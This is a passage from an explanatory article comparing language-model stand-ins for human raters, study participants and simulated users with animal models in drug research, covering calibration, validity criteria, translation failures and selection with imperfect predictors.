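Batistoni and colleagues then trained the models on a pilot sample from each trial and used their predictions for calibration. In Sweden, this increased precision by up to 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 people to the existing 1,657. Calibration didn't help in Ghana, where the questionnaire had not asked about attitudes to vaccination. A simple regression on four questionnaire items about vaccines did almost as well in Sweden, so the language models contributed little to the gain there.

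Other comparisons also favour simpler predictors. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), the best language models made a health survey's averages as precise as adding 2.6% more respondents would have, compared with 12.2% for a statistical model trained on earlier survey data. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a language model that failed to predict who would reoffend because it relied on the usual link between past and future offences, which didn't hold among the people in that trial.

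Better models should raise these gains, but disagreement among raters limits how far. Suppose two raters agree on two pairs in three, again roughly as in AlpacaFarm. The best possible simulation would predict exactly what share of raters prefers each answer, but not which rater will be asked. Its r² would be one third, and a hundred human labels combined with it would be worth at most 150 human labels alone.

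Calibration may bring larger gains for judging text than for predicting behaviour. In a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman expects larger gains when trained people label text with a codebook, because they disagree less than survey participants do. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. At an r² of 0.4 or more, a hundred labels become as informative as at least 167. The 65% agreement in the earlier example gives an r² of 0.09. Calibration is therefore more promising for checking whether an answer follows clear instructions than for measuring which of two good answers people prefer.

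Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher with enough human answers to measure the model's bias may already have enough to answer the original question. They think the extra work is easier to justify where precision matters a great deal and human data is expensive, as in trials of health interventions.

Even when simulation is cheap, it can still be best to spend most of the budget on people. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out how to spend $5,000 when a human answer costs $5 and a simulated one costs a cent. The best plan spends $4,850 on 970 people and $150 on simulated answers. It is as precise as a study of about 1,900 people, but the example uses invented data in which human and simulated answers correlate at roughly 0.64 to 0.77. At the correlation implied by the moral dilemmas, the same plan would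 be as precise as a study of about 1,100 people, compared with the 1,000 the money would pay for without simulation.

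## The case that a simulated human is a forecast and not a model of a person

Calibration corrects simulated answers regardless of how the model produced them, but Schulz and Scheuber think the process matters. A language model's training text describes how people react in an enormous range of situations, so the model can give the expected reaction even if nothing inside it works as it does in a person. Its answer is then a forecast of what people would do. The forecast may be good, but an experiment on the model is not like an experiment on a rat, whose behaviour may share a cause with a patient's.

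### A chatbot fills in an anxiety questionnaire

Their main example is a 2025 experiment in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item clinical anxiety questionnaire. Given the questionnaire alone, GPT-4 scored in the range that means little or no anxiety in a person. After a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush, it scored in the high-anxiety range. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, its score was between the other two. Ben-Zion and colleagues concluded that the exercise had worked.

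In 2026, Wekenborg and colleagues similarly reported that a mindfulness exercise lowered language models' ratings of their own sadness and anxiety. They proposed testing psychological treatments on language models before trying them on patients. To support this, they cited rodent models of schizophrenia, which inform research on the illness even though a rodent may not have delusions.

But GPT-4's training text includes clinical textbooks, questionnaires and first-person reports. Anyone who knew that literature could guess how a person would answer after reading about an ambush, and how the answers would change after a relaxation exercise. GPT-4 could have produced the same scores by predicting a likely continuation of the text. Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation. It doesn't apply to a helpless rat, because the rat can't have learned its behavior from written descriptions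 of helplessness.

To test how predictable the results were, Schulz and Scheuber asked three language models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall, though not the score for every condition. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text. It doesn't rule out such a state either, because a model that shared the human process would give the same answers. Wekenborg and colleagues' own data give more reason for doubt, because the mindfulness exercise also cut the ratings by more than half in models that nobody had tried to make sad or anxious.

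### Three criteria for a model of a person

Schulz and Scheuber propose three criteria for deciding when an experiment on an AI system is evidence about a psychological process in people.

The cause criterion requires that the system's history changed it. Researchers can test this by comparing the system with an identical copy that skipped the history, which is impossible with a patient. They should also check whether the change persists in a new conversation. GPT-4's weights, the numbers learned in training, never changed. Its high scores therefore depended on the story being in the conversation, and the relaxation exercise had no lasting change to treat.

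To meet the alternatives criterion, researchers must rule out every explanation other than a process shared with people. When they induce a state with text, they can test for extrapolation by asking outside models to predict the result, as Schulz and Scheuber did. When training has changed the weights, they can give the training examples to a copy of the model from before the training to read. If the copy then behaves like the trained model, the training provides no evidence that a description couldn't provide. They also need to check for other explanations, such as the model playing a character or tending to agree with any statement.

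The correspondence criterion concerns which human process the system shares. Schulz and Scheuber derive it from Willner's three validities by ruling out two. Face validity can't help, because a system trained on descriptions of people will resemble people anyway. Predictive validity requires a response to treatments that work in patients, but a language model can't take a drug, and psychotherapy delivered as text is more text to extrapolate from. The remaining option, construct validity, requires researchers to name rival theories of the human condition and find an intervention for which the theories predict different results and outside models can't predict the result. The precedent is Amat's experiment, which distinguished between the two explanations of helplessness in rats.

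Compulsive behaviour is an example of what this would involve for a machine. One theory is that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have weak control over actions aimed at a goal, and a rival theory is that their habits are too strong. Researchers could train an agent to earn a reward, make the reward worthless and see whether the agent keeps responding. But they might already be able to predict that it would from text about habits. They would learn more by silencing the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response. The agent should then stop responding for the worthless reward if excess habit is the cause, and carry on if weak control is. Nobody has run this experiment, and current networks rarely have parts that researchers can separate so cleanly.

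Even a successful result would show only that a mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour, and people might produce it another way. Trott makes the same point about language research in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, but still finds LLMs useful, partly because researchers can inspect their internals.

Schulz and Scheuber then applied the criteria to 43 published studies. Eleven met the cause criterion in full and 25 in part. No study of a system trained on text tested for extrapolation with either of the methods above. Nine studies avoided the extrapolation problem, either because the system had never been trained on text or because every condition received the same input. In 13 studies, the data supported an alternative explanation. Only three studies, including one by Schulz, tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive.

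The audit shows that researchers have done little testing, but not that extrapolation explains their results. Its ratings also came from two language models from different developers, and no human checked them. The models agreed on the classification of 41 of the 43 studies, but agreed less on the alternatives criterion, where they had to weigh partial evidence.

### Similar words, different meaning

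A model that extrapolates from text may go wrong when a sentence looks familiar but means something new. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), using thirty moral scenarios from an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated with people's at 0.95. They changed a few words in each scenario to give it a very different meaning. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him".

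The researchers randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both sets. One was Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) presented in *Centaur* as a foundation model of human cognition. They trained an existing model, Llama 3.1, further on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. This training ought to have given Centaur an advantage in predicting people's reactions.

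| Rater | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 points |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 points |

On average, people rated campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.6 and campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted ones −1.35. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were 3.86 and 3.81. Centaur's ratings changed more than the GPT models' did, but they matched people's ratings no better than Llama's did, so Centaur's extra training made little difference here.

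But some of the reworded scenarios are nonsense. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone closes an elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, who had also led the study that supplied the originals, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people how confusing they found each scenario. People found Schröder's reworded scenarios the most confusing and disagreed most about them. Across four models, including GPT-5, the average error was 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced the gap to 0.63 points. Adjusting for disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44 points, which was no longer statistically significant. But with only thirty pairs of scenarios, the data were still compatible with a gap of a full point.

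Dillion and colleagues also wrote 72 new scenarios that changed the meaning of old ones but still made sense. The models' ratings of the new scenarios correlated at 0.89 to 0.95 with those of 727 Americans. Language models can therefore follow many changes of meaning, and Schröder's correlations probably exaggerate how often they fail to do so. But the scenario about rightfully convicted prisoners also makes sense, and GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, still got it badly wrong.

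Good predictions on new sentences don't show that a model judges as people do. Another of Dillion's results suggests treating it as a forecaster. To estimate how widely people's opinions varied, the researchers could ask a model the same question 500 times, treating the answers as if they came from 500 people, or ask it directly to estimate the spread of human answers. The direct estimates were generally closer to the real spread.

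### The same answer for different reasons

*Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) describes six fallacies in the case for replacing research participants. One is to infer that a model and a person use the same process because their answers match. A digital clock and a mechanical clock can show the same time by different means. Another is to treat a model's answers as direct evidence about people, which Lin rejects for much the same reasons as Hullman and colleagues do.

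Lin also objects to treating a model as an average person, because developers train models to outperform average people and use text that overrepresents Western and educated people. Lin's argument that language models have no minds and no experience of the world matters less for simulated raters, which only have to predict people's choices. A system without experience might do that well.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) gives several examples of how differences in process can have practical effects. On a test about tactless remarks, an older Llama model outperformed both people and GPT-4 by treating characters as unaware that they were being tactless. When researchers added stories implying that the character did know, the model failed to adjust. In another experiment, when researchers raised a product's price from $5 to $8, the model responded as if competitors' prices and the rest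 of the market had changed too. Its simulated customers initially became more likely to buy as the price rose. Explaining the experiment to the model restored a plausible demand curve.

Agreement on a verdict can also hide disagreement about the reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared how five models and two groups of people judged a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or stayed silent. The models ranked the doctor's moral character as people did, but they portrayed whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. In four of the models, competitive motives were also less strongly linked to judgments of character than in people. If a new version of the story made the doctor's rivalry with a colleague obvious, people might change their verdict more than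 the models would.

### Does a developer need more than a forecast?

A developer choosing between two chatbots needs only a reliable forecast of which one people will prefer. Similarly, the learned helplessness test could screen antidepressants even though its standard explanation was wrong. Even critics of Centaur can accept that it is useful. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes it as a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition", which could suit an engineer even if it disappoints a psychologist. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) finds no contradiction in praising Centaur's predictions while holding that it only completes stories about experiments.

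Schulz and Scheuber don't object to forecasts. They don't apply their criteria to claims about predicting survey answers, because researchers can check those claims against human data. They would likewise judge a treatment pilot on a language model by comparing it with trials in people.

The difficulty comes with new kinds of input, where nobody has yet compared the simulation with real people. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face. One group received a shock after seeing the face, another watched someone else receive the shock, and a third was only told that a shock would follow. All three groups showed the same skin response when they could see the face. When the face appeared too briefly to notice consciously, the group that had only been told about the shock no longer responded. A language model trained on descriptions of human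 reactions most resembles that group, and it could match people in every familiar case but still fail on a new kind of input.

Centaur-style models lose much of their advantage on unfamiliar experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data. All fourteen beat the best model without that training at predicting new participants in the same experiments, but only three did on eighteen new experiments. The comparison put the smallest models at a disadvantage, because the untrained model was among the largest. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a similar weakness in Centaur itself. On a card-sorting test absent from its training data, Centaur predicted people's choices less accurately than a model designed for the test.

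The models relied on more than superficial patterns, though. When Oh and Gobet hid the task content and the feedback but left earlier choices visible, the models lost about three quarters of what they had learned. Larger models also did better on new experiments, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

More tests like this could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would choose inputs unlike any they had used to validate a model, record its predictions and only then ask people. If the predictions stayed accurate across many kinds of new input, developers would have good reason to trust them without knowing how the model produced them. It would also help if a model's confidence predicted its errors, because developers could then send the cases it was likely to get wrong to people. In the tests by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-5's confidence in its moral ratings was unrelated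 to the size of its errors, although it was more informative about how well GPT-5 had estimated the spread of people's opinions.

Those who ask for a shared process would also need to show that a model with one predicts people's responses to new inputs better than a good forecaster does. Since none of the 43 studies met the correspondence criterion, researchers don't yet have such a model to test.

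## Why did results in animals fail to carry over to patients?

Medicine has decades of experience testing new treatments on stand-ins for patients. Researchers pick a treatment because it worked in animals, but clinical trials usually show that it doesn't work in people. The reasons vary, and sometimes the problem was flawed experiments rather than differences between animals and people.

### How often animal results carry over

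Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, used 122 systematic reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. To allow time for development, they looked only at the 281 treatments whose first animal study was at least ten years old. Half had reached a human study, 40% had reached a randomised trial and 5% had received regulatory approval. The approval rate was 1% for circulatory diseases, including stroke, and 20% for cancer, though only 15 of the treatments were for cancer.

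The paper also reports 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. For each of 62 treatments, the researchers compared the share of clinical studies with positive results to the share of animal studies with positive results, and pooled the ratios. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 86 of every 100 treatments had the same result in both. Two treatments with ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, pooled with equal weight on the logarithmic scale usual for ratios, would give about 0.87, even though neither had similar shares of positive studies in animals and people. Many of the clinical studies were also small early trials without controls. Overall, 79% of the animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials.

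In a newer review, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026) examined 1,257 studies, published between 1990 and 2010, that tested treatments for acute injuries in small animals, mostly rats and mice. They found evidence that the treatments in 251 of the studies (20%) had gone on to human trials. Those studies covered 83 drugs with a known outcome. Regulators approved three as new drugs for the injury studied in animals, and four more with caveats, such as approval that predated modern trial requirements. They approved another 29 only for other conditions.

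Even the three clear successes later turned out to have serious safety problems. Researchers had tested one of these treatments, human growth hormone, in animals with burns. In a trial of 532 intensive-care patients, 44% of those who received it died, compared with 18% of the others. A treatment's popularity among animal researchers did not predict success in patients either. Progesterone had one of the highest rates of progress from animal studies to human trials, but it failed in two large trials of patients with brain injuries.

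*Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) gathered 121 sources and found reported success rates from 0% to 100%. Part of the spread comes from the choice of statistic. In one dataset on rats and dogs, animal results matched human results 74% of the time overall, 68% of the time when the animal result was positive, and 79% when it was negative.

Low approval rates alone don't prove that animals are bad stand-ins for patients. Sueur (2026), in *The 5% Problem*, argues for moving away from animal experiments but accepts that treatments also fail because money runs out, manufacturing proves difficult or a trial is poorly designed. Sueur still counts a treatment that turns out to be useless or toxic in people as a failure of the animal model, because the animal results had suggested otherwise.

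But even a good animal model will lead to many failed trials if few candidate compounds work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 compounds would help patients, and an animal test passes 9 of those 10 along with a tenth of the useless ones. Then 108 compounds go to trial and 9 succeed. That success rate is only 8%, but it is about eight times the 1% expected from picking compounds at random.

A fair assessment of animal tests would also need to include treatments that failed in animals, but almost nobody tries those on patients. Leenaars and colleagues did not expect to find published trials of them. Researchers therefore find out when a treatment that worked in animals fails in patients, but learn very little about treatments that failed in animals and would have worked in patients.

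### A stroke drug that met every criterion

Researchers can't tell from the approval rate why a particular treatment failed, so they have to go back to the original experiments, as they did with NXY-059. This drug was meant to protect the brain after a stroke by neutralizing highly reactive molecules called free radicals. It worked in rats, mice, rabbits and marmosets, and the animal evidence met all the criteria that a group from universities and industry had set for deciding when a stroke drug was ready to test in people. According to *Neuroprotection for Stroke*, the first large clinical trial caused excitement because patients on the drug had less disability three months later.

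The company that made the drug then paid for a second trial, twice as large, to confirm the result. In *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (2007), Shuaib, Lees and colleagues randomly assigned 3,306 patients to a three-day infusion of the drug or a placebo, starting within six hours of the first symptoms. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which. After 90 days, the two groups were equally disabled.

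In *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia*, Macleod and colleagues (2008) reviewed the animal studies. Nine publications, covering 408 animals, had measured how much brain tissue died. On average, the drug reduced the damage by 43%. But only three of the nine reported assigning animals to treatment at random. Only two of those also reported the other standard protections against bias, which are hiding the assignment from the person who induced the stroke and from the person who measured the damage.

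| Feature of the animal study | Reduction in damage with the feature | Reduction without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 20.3% | 52.8% |
| Assignment hidden while inducing the stroke | 25.1% | 54.0% |
| Animals with high blood pressure | 17.6% | 47.8% |

The first two features could plausibly matter. Researchers cause a stroke in a rat by blocking an artery, which takes skill. Someone who knows that a rat is about to get the drug may operate a little more gently, or may blame a bad result on the surgery and discard the rat. Hiding the assignment from the person who measured the damage made no significant difference, so most of the bias may have entered earlier. But there were only nine publications and the three comparisons overlap, so no one can say how much each feature contributed.

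Bias can't fully explain the failure, because even the randomised animal studies showed a benefit of about 20%. The animals also differed from the patients. In the second trial, 77% of patients had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 7% of the animals, and the drug worked less well in animals with high blood pressure. Half of the animals received it within 145 minutes, while patients waited 228 minutes on average. *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era*, a 2026 review, concludes only that this molecule didn't help these patients at this dose and time. The failure doesn't show that free radicals are unimportant in stroke.

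An evaluation that uses an LLM judge would go wrong in the same way if the developer knew which answers came from the new chatbot while deciding which verdicts to discard as malfunctions. The developer could also repeat the mismatch between animals and patients by validating the judge on short, clear questions and then using it on long, confused conversations.

### Mistaking chance for a longer life

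The standard animal for studying amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, is a mouse with 23 copies of a mutated human gene. By 2008, at least 50 publications had described treatments that made these mice live longer, but only riluzole had worked in patients, and it added perhaps two months of life.

Scott, Kranz and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier successes in mice (*Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model*, 2008). Their institute tested more than 70 drugs on 18,000 mice over five years and found no significant effect, good or bad, from any of them.

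To find out why other laboratories had done so much better, they ran 5,000 imaginary drug trials on their records of untreated mice. In each trial, a computer picked four mice at random as the "treated" group and four more as "controls", then compared the groups' average lifespans. The averages differed by more than 5% in 58% of the trials, although no mouse had received a drug.

Most of the noise had identifiable sources. About a tenth of the institute's mice had died of something other than ALS, such as an infection, at an average age of 100 days instead of the usual 134. A few had lost copies of the mutated gene and lived to about 195 days. Many of these long-lived mice were siblings, so a drug could look effective because one unusual litter was in the treated group. Excluding both kinds of mice cut the rate of false effects from 58% to 36%, and dividing littermates evenly between the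 groups cut it to 30%. False effects almost disappeared when each group also had 24 mice, compared with 5 to 10 in most published studies.

Scott and colleagues then compared 81 published effects with the range that chance could produce. Sixty-nine fell within that range if the laboratories had failed to exclude the unusual mice, and 45 did even if every laboratory had excluded them. The researchers also retested several of the treatments with larger, better-matched groups.

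| Treatment | Mice per group, original study | Gain in lifespan, original study | Mice per group, retest | Gain in lifespan, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 | 24–28 | 49.0% | 40 | 1.9% |
| Celecoxib | 27–28 | 25.0% | 90 | 0.5% |
| Creatine | 12 | 19.8% | 40 | 0.7% |
| Minocycline | 7 | 15.8% | 48 | −0.6% |
| Ceftriaxone | 20 | 10.7% | 63 | 1.0% |
| Riluzole | 8 | 10.4% | 40 | 2.0% |

No retest found a statistically significant effect, although each had a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one. By then, celecoxib, creatine and minocycline had also failed in patients. For those three drugs, the results of the carefully run mouse studies matched those of the human trials, and a company that had waited for the mouse results could have saved the cost of the trials.

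The mouse may still be a poor model. Scott and colleagues point out that 23 copies of the gene may cause a disease so aggressive that almost no drug could slow it. If no drug ever works in the mouse, its results will agree with every failed trial but miss any drug that helps patients. Testing riluzole, the only drug known to help patients, didn't settle the matter, because if its benefit is as small in mice as in people, even groups of more than 50 mice would have been too small to show it.

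Flexible analysis adds to the problem of small samples. *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results* describes a study of one type of nerve connection in one kind of mouse. The researchers could conclude from a single dataset that the connections had grown, shrunk or stayed the same, depending on how they sampled and analysed the data. Of the 105 ALS papers they reviewed, 100 reported a significant result for a main measure.

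A developer would repeat this mistake by trying fifty versions of a training recipe, scoring each with an LLM judge on a few dozen questions, and announcing the highest-scoring one as an improvement. The developer can run an equivalent of the imaginary drug trials by splitting one chatbot's answers into two random groups and checking how often the judge's scores appear to favor one group.

### A test that finds more of the same

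The forced swim test, for decades a standard way to screen antidepressants, had a problem that larger samples would not have fixed. A researcher puts a rat or mouse into a container of water it can't escape and records how long it floats without moving. Conventional antidepressants shorten that time, as *Preclinical models for evaluating psychedelics in the treatment of major depressive disorder* explains.

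Roger Porsolt, who developed the test, took the floating as a sign of despair. *Forced swim stressor* lists evidence against this. Animals float more once they know the test, as if they had learned to save energy, and giving them a way out doesn't reduce the floating. In one experiment, floating rats were also less likely to sink than swimming ones. Porsolt's explanation was doubtful, as was the one for learned helplessness, but the test could still have been useful for sorting drugs. *Evidence-based severity assessment of the forced swim test in the rat* notes that licensed antidepressants changed the time spent floating in many studies, but warns that studies with negative results often go unpublished.

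According to *Modelling cognitive affective biases in major depressive disorder using rodents*, researchers developed and validated the test with antidepressants that act on monoamines, a group of signalling chemicals that includes serotonin. A test chosen because it responds to such drugs will be good at finding similar ones, including some that are no better than those patients already have. But it may miss a drug that relieves depression by other means, as van der Staay and colleagues warned about models chosen this way.

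*Encore*, a review of animal models of depression, reports that large drug companies ran 109 compounds through the test and took 31 of them into human studies. Seven of those had antidepressant effects, and regulators approved none. These numbers alone don't justify the review's description of the outcome as catastrophic. Seven successes out of 31 might be better than companies would have achieved without the test, and we can't tell from the figures how many of the other 78 compounds would have worked.

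Newer drugs provide a more direct check. Psychedelics, which researchers are studying as a treatment for depression, have given inconsistent results in the swim test. Differences in animal strain or measurement timing may explain some of the inconsistency, so it isn't yet clear that the test fails to detect their effects.

An LLM judge validated only on answers from older chatbots could have the same weakness. It could favour new answers that share the strengths of the old ones and mark down a better answer of an unfamiliar kind.

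### One dataset, opposite verdicts

Unlike researchers in the earlier cases, two groups studying inflammation in mice did not agree on what would count as success. They analysed the same data and reached opposite conclusions about whether the mouse was a good model.

Junhee Seok and colleagues compared how gene activity changed in people and mice after burns, injuries and exposure to a bacterial toxin. They found virtually no correlation between the changes in about 5,000 human genes involved in the response and those in the matching mouse genes, according to *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations*. They concluded that mice "poorly mimic" human inflammatory diseases, but Keizo Takao and Tsuyoshi Miyakawa reanalysed the data and concluded that mice "greatly mimic" them.

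*Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* traces the disagreement to the choice of genes. Seok's group included every gene that had changed in people, whether or not it had changed in mice. Takao and Miyakawa included only genes that had changed significantly in both.

The measured agreement between mice and people can depend heavily on which genes are counted. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 genes change in injured people and 60 change in injured mice. Thirty change in both, 27 of them in the same direction. Those 27 are 90% of the genes that change in both species, but only 27% of the genes that change in people. A researcher with only mouse data needs to know what share of the 60 mouse genes change the same way in people, which is 45%.

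Takao and Miyakawa's method is less useful for prediction because it needs the human results to decide which mouse results to count. It can still show that the two species respond alike where both respond. Weidner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, proposed a third method, which compares whole sets of related genes and so avoids an arbitrary cut-off for each gene. They found that some mouse models resembled the human diseases and others did not, so no single verdict could cover all mouse models.

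The same dispute could arise over an LLM judge if one group counted every pair of answers and another counted only the pairs on which both the judge and the human raters had a clear preference. For example, the 78% agreement that Lee and colleagues reported for summaries covers only pairs about which the annotators were confident.

### Choosing by an imperfect predictor

Even with better experiments and agreed measures, a stand-in would still predict the outcome imperfectly. One response is to test more candidates, as drug companies did on an enormous scale. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that chemists could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year in the 1990s as in the 1980s, and that automated screening later cut the cost of testing them tenfold. Yet the cost of research and development per new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly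 a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

Scannell and Bosley explain this with a model of selection. Each candidate has a score on some test, such as an animal experiment, and a true value, such as its benefit to patients. The correlation between the two across all candidates is r. A company sees only the scores and takes the highest-scoring candidates forward. Scannell and Bosley calculated what share of the chosen candidates would succeed for different values of r and different numbers of candidates tested. When good candidates were rare, raising r by 0.1 often helped more than testing ten times as many candidates. When r was very low, testing more candidates made almost no difference.

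A simplified version, in which the company takes only the single best candidate, shows why. Measure both the score and the true value in standard deviations from the average, and assume that both follow the normal bell curve. A candidate that scores y then has an expected true value of r × y. For the best of N candidates, this gives

expected true value = r × expected highest score among N

The highest score among 100 candidates is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If r is 0.5, the winner's true value is therefore about 1.25 on average. If r is 0.4, it is only 1.00, and the company would need about 700 candidates to raise it to 1.25.

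| Candidates tested | Expected highest score | Winner's true value, r = 0.3 | Winner's true value, r = 0.4 | Winner's true value, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 700 | 3.14 | 0.94 | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| 40,000 | 4.18 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.09 |

The highest score rises very slowly as the number of candidates grows, whereas the benefit is proportional to r. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it takes 40,000 candidates to get the same benefit as 100 gave before.

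The same formula predicts that the winner will do worse in patients than its test score suggests. With 100 candidates and an r of 0.5, the winner scores 2.51 in the test but only 1.25 in patients, because part of its test score came from luck or from qualities that matter only in the test. Ineichen and colleagues cite a review of 37 stroke treatments whose effects shrank from animal studies to early trials and again from early trials to large ones. The review attributed this to weak study designs and small samples, but picking treatments for their high scores would produce some shrinkage even if every study had been run perfectly.

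Adding more tests does not always make up for weak ones. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a company looks for candidates whose true value is in the top tenth. With a single test that has a 0.9 correlation with true value, it finds one for every 14 candidates screened. With two successive tests that each have a correlation of 0.7, it must screen 33 candidates to find one, and with three at 0.6, it must screen 70. The single test also lets through a smaller share of bad candidates. Adding a second test can even lower the share of good candidates among those selected if its results correlate strongly with the first test's but only weakly with true value.

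Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average r has fallen over time because once a good model has led to effective treatments for a disease, researchers move on to diseases without good treatments, where the models are worse. This hypothesis is hard to test because measuring r directly would require giving patients a wide range of drug candidates, including those that had done badly in animals.

A developer who generates 100 answers to a question and keeps the one that an LLM judge scores highest is making the same kind of selection. Improving the judge's correlation with real quality from 0.4 to 0.5 would help as much as generating 700 answers instead of 100. Adding a second judge that scores answers in much the same way would help little. The calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the judge is as accurate on the answers it scores highest as on ordinary ones. A judge may also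 become less useful over time, because once chatbots stop making the mistakes it detects well, it has to compare answers on qualities it judges less reliably.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A developer can check a simulated judge against people far faster than a drug company can check an animal model against patients. Among the treatments that progressed, Ineichen and colleagues found a median of 5 years from the first animal study to the first human one, 7 years to a randomised trial and 10 to approval. In AlpacaFarm, the equivalent human experiment took days. Speed also makes it possible to measure r properly. No doctor would give patients a drug that had failed in animals, but a developer can safely show people most of the answers that a judge rejected and count how many they prefer. This makes errors of omission, which medical researchers rarely see, as easy to count as errors of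 commission.

Developers can also copy a judge exactly. Groups of mice always differ, and much of the false evidence in ALS research came from differences in their genes, litters and causes of death. A developer can give identical copies of a judge two versions of an answer, so any consistent difference between their verdicts must come from the answers. But the copies also share the same biases, so a thousand verdicts on the same pair of answers give a precise measurement of only one judge's opinion. Collecting more verdicts can't reveal a preference for long answers that all the copies share.

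The third difference is that language models learn from human writing, including many descriptions of what people like, fear and complain about. This should make them better at predicting familiar human reactions than animal research would suggest, and it may explain some of their high correlations with survey experiments. It also makes success on old studies weaker evidence, because a model may have been trained on the results, which can't happen with a mouse.

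Mice do have the advantage of staying the same over time. Scott and colleagues found an average lifespan of 134 days, almost exactly what seven laboratories had reported ten years earlier. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a developer who switches to a new version of a judge can't assume that the old validation still applies, even if the new version is better at most things.

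The quick check is also limited to things that people can judge quickly. A rater can say within a minute which of two answers seems better, but finding out whether a year of conversations with a chatbot leaves someone healthier or lonelier takes at least a year. The developer has to wait for that result, just as the drug company does.

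## Does a more realistic simulated user make a better stand-in?

A conversation with a customer-service agent takes only minutes, so researchers can give a real person and a simulated user the same task and compare them. To test an agent, developers have the simulated user (the "simulator") play the customer and count how often the agent succeeds. To train an agent, they have it practise on the simulator and reward the conversations that go well. The evidence is mixed on whether a simulator that behaves more like a person is better for these purposes, although it ought to be.

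### Comparing 31 simulators with 451 people

Much of that evidence comes from τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks. The simulator gets written instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and chats with an agent that can look up and change database records. At the end, a program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same briefs to 451 US residents. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, talking to an agent running on GPT-5.2. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customers with the same agent.

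They scored each simulator on six measures and averaged them into an index out of 100. Four of the measures describe behaviour: how users write, how they give out information, how they handle uncertainty and how they react when something goes wrong. Each of these combines several features, such as the share of messages containing a polite word. For each feature, the researchers compared the simulator's value, M, with the human value, H:

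similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of about 48. The fifth measure compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty, found the gap between the two rates at each level, and subtracted the average gap from 100. The sixth compares the ratings that models and people gave to the same conversations.

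The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another in the same way.

The simulated users were generally easier for the agent to serve than real people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. When the agent requested a name and postcode for a return, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o replied in full sentences. The person took eight turns to finish, compared with three for GPT-4o. Simulators were also less likely to complain about the agent and more likely to suggest trying something else. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

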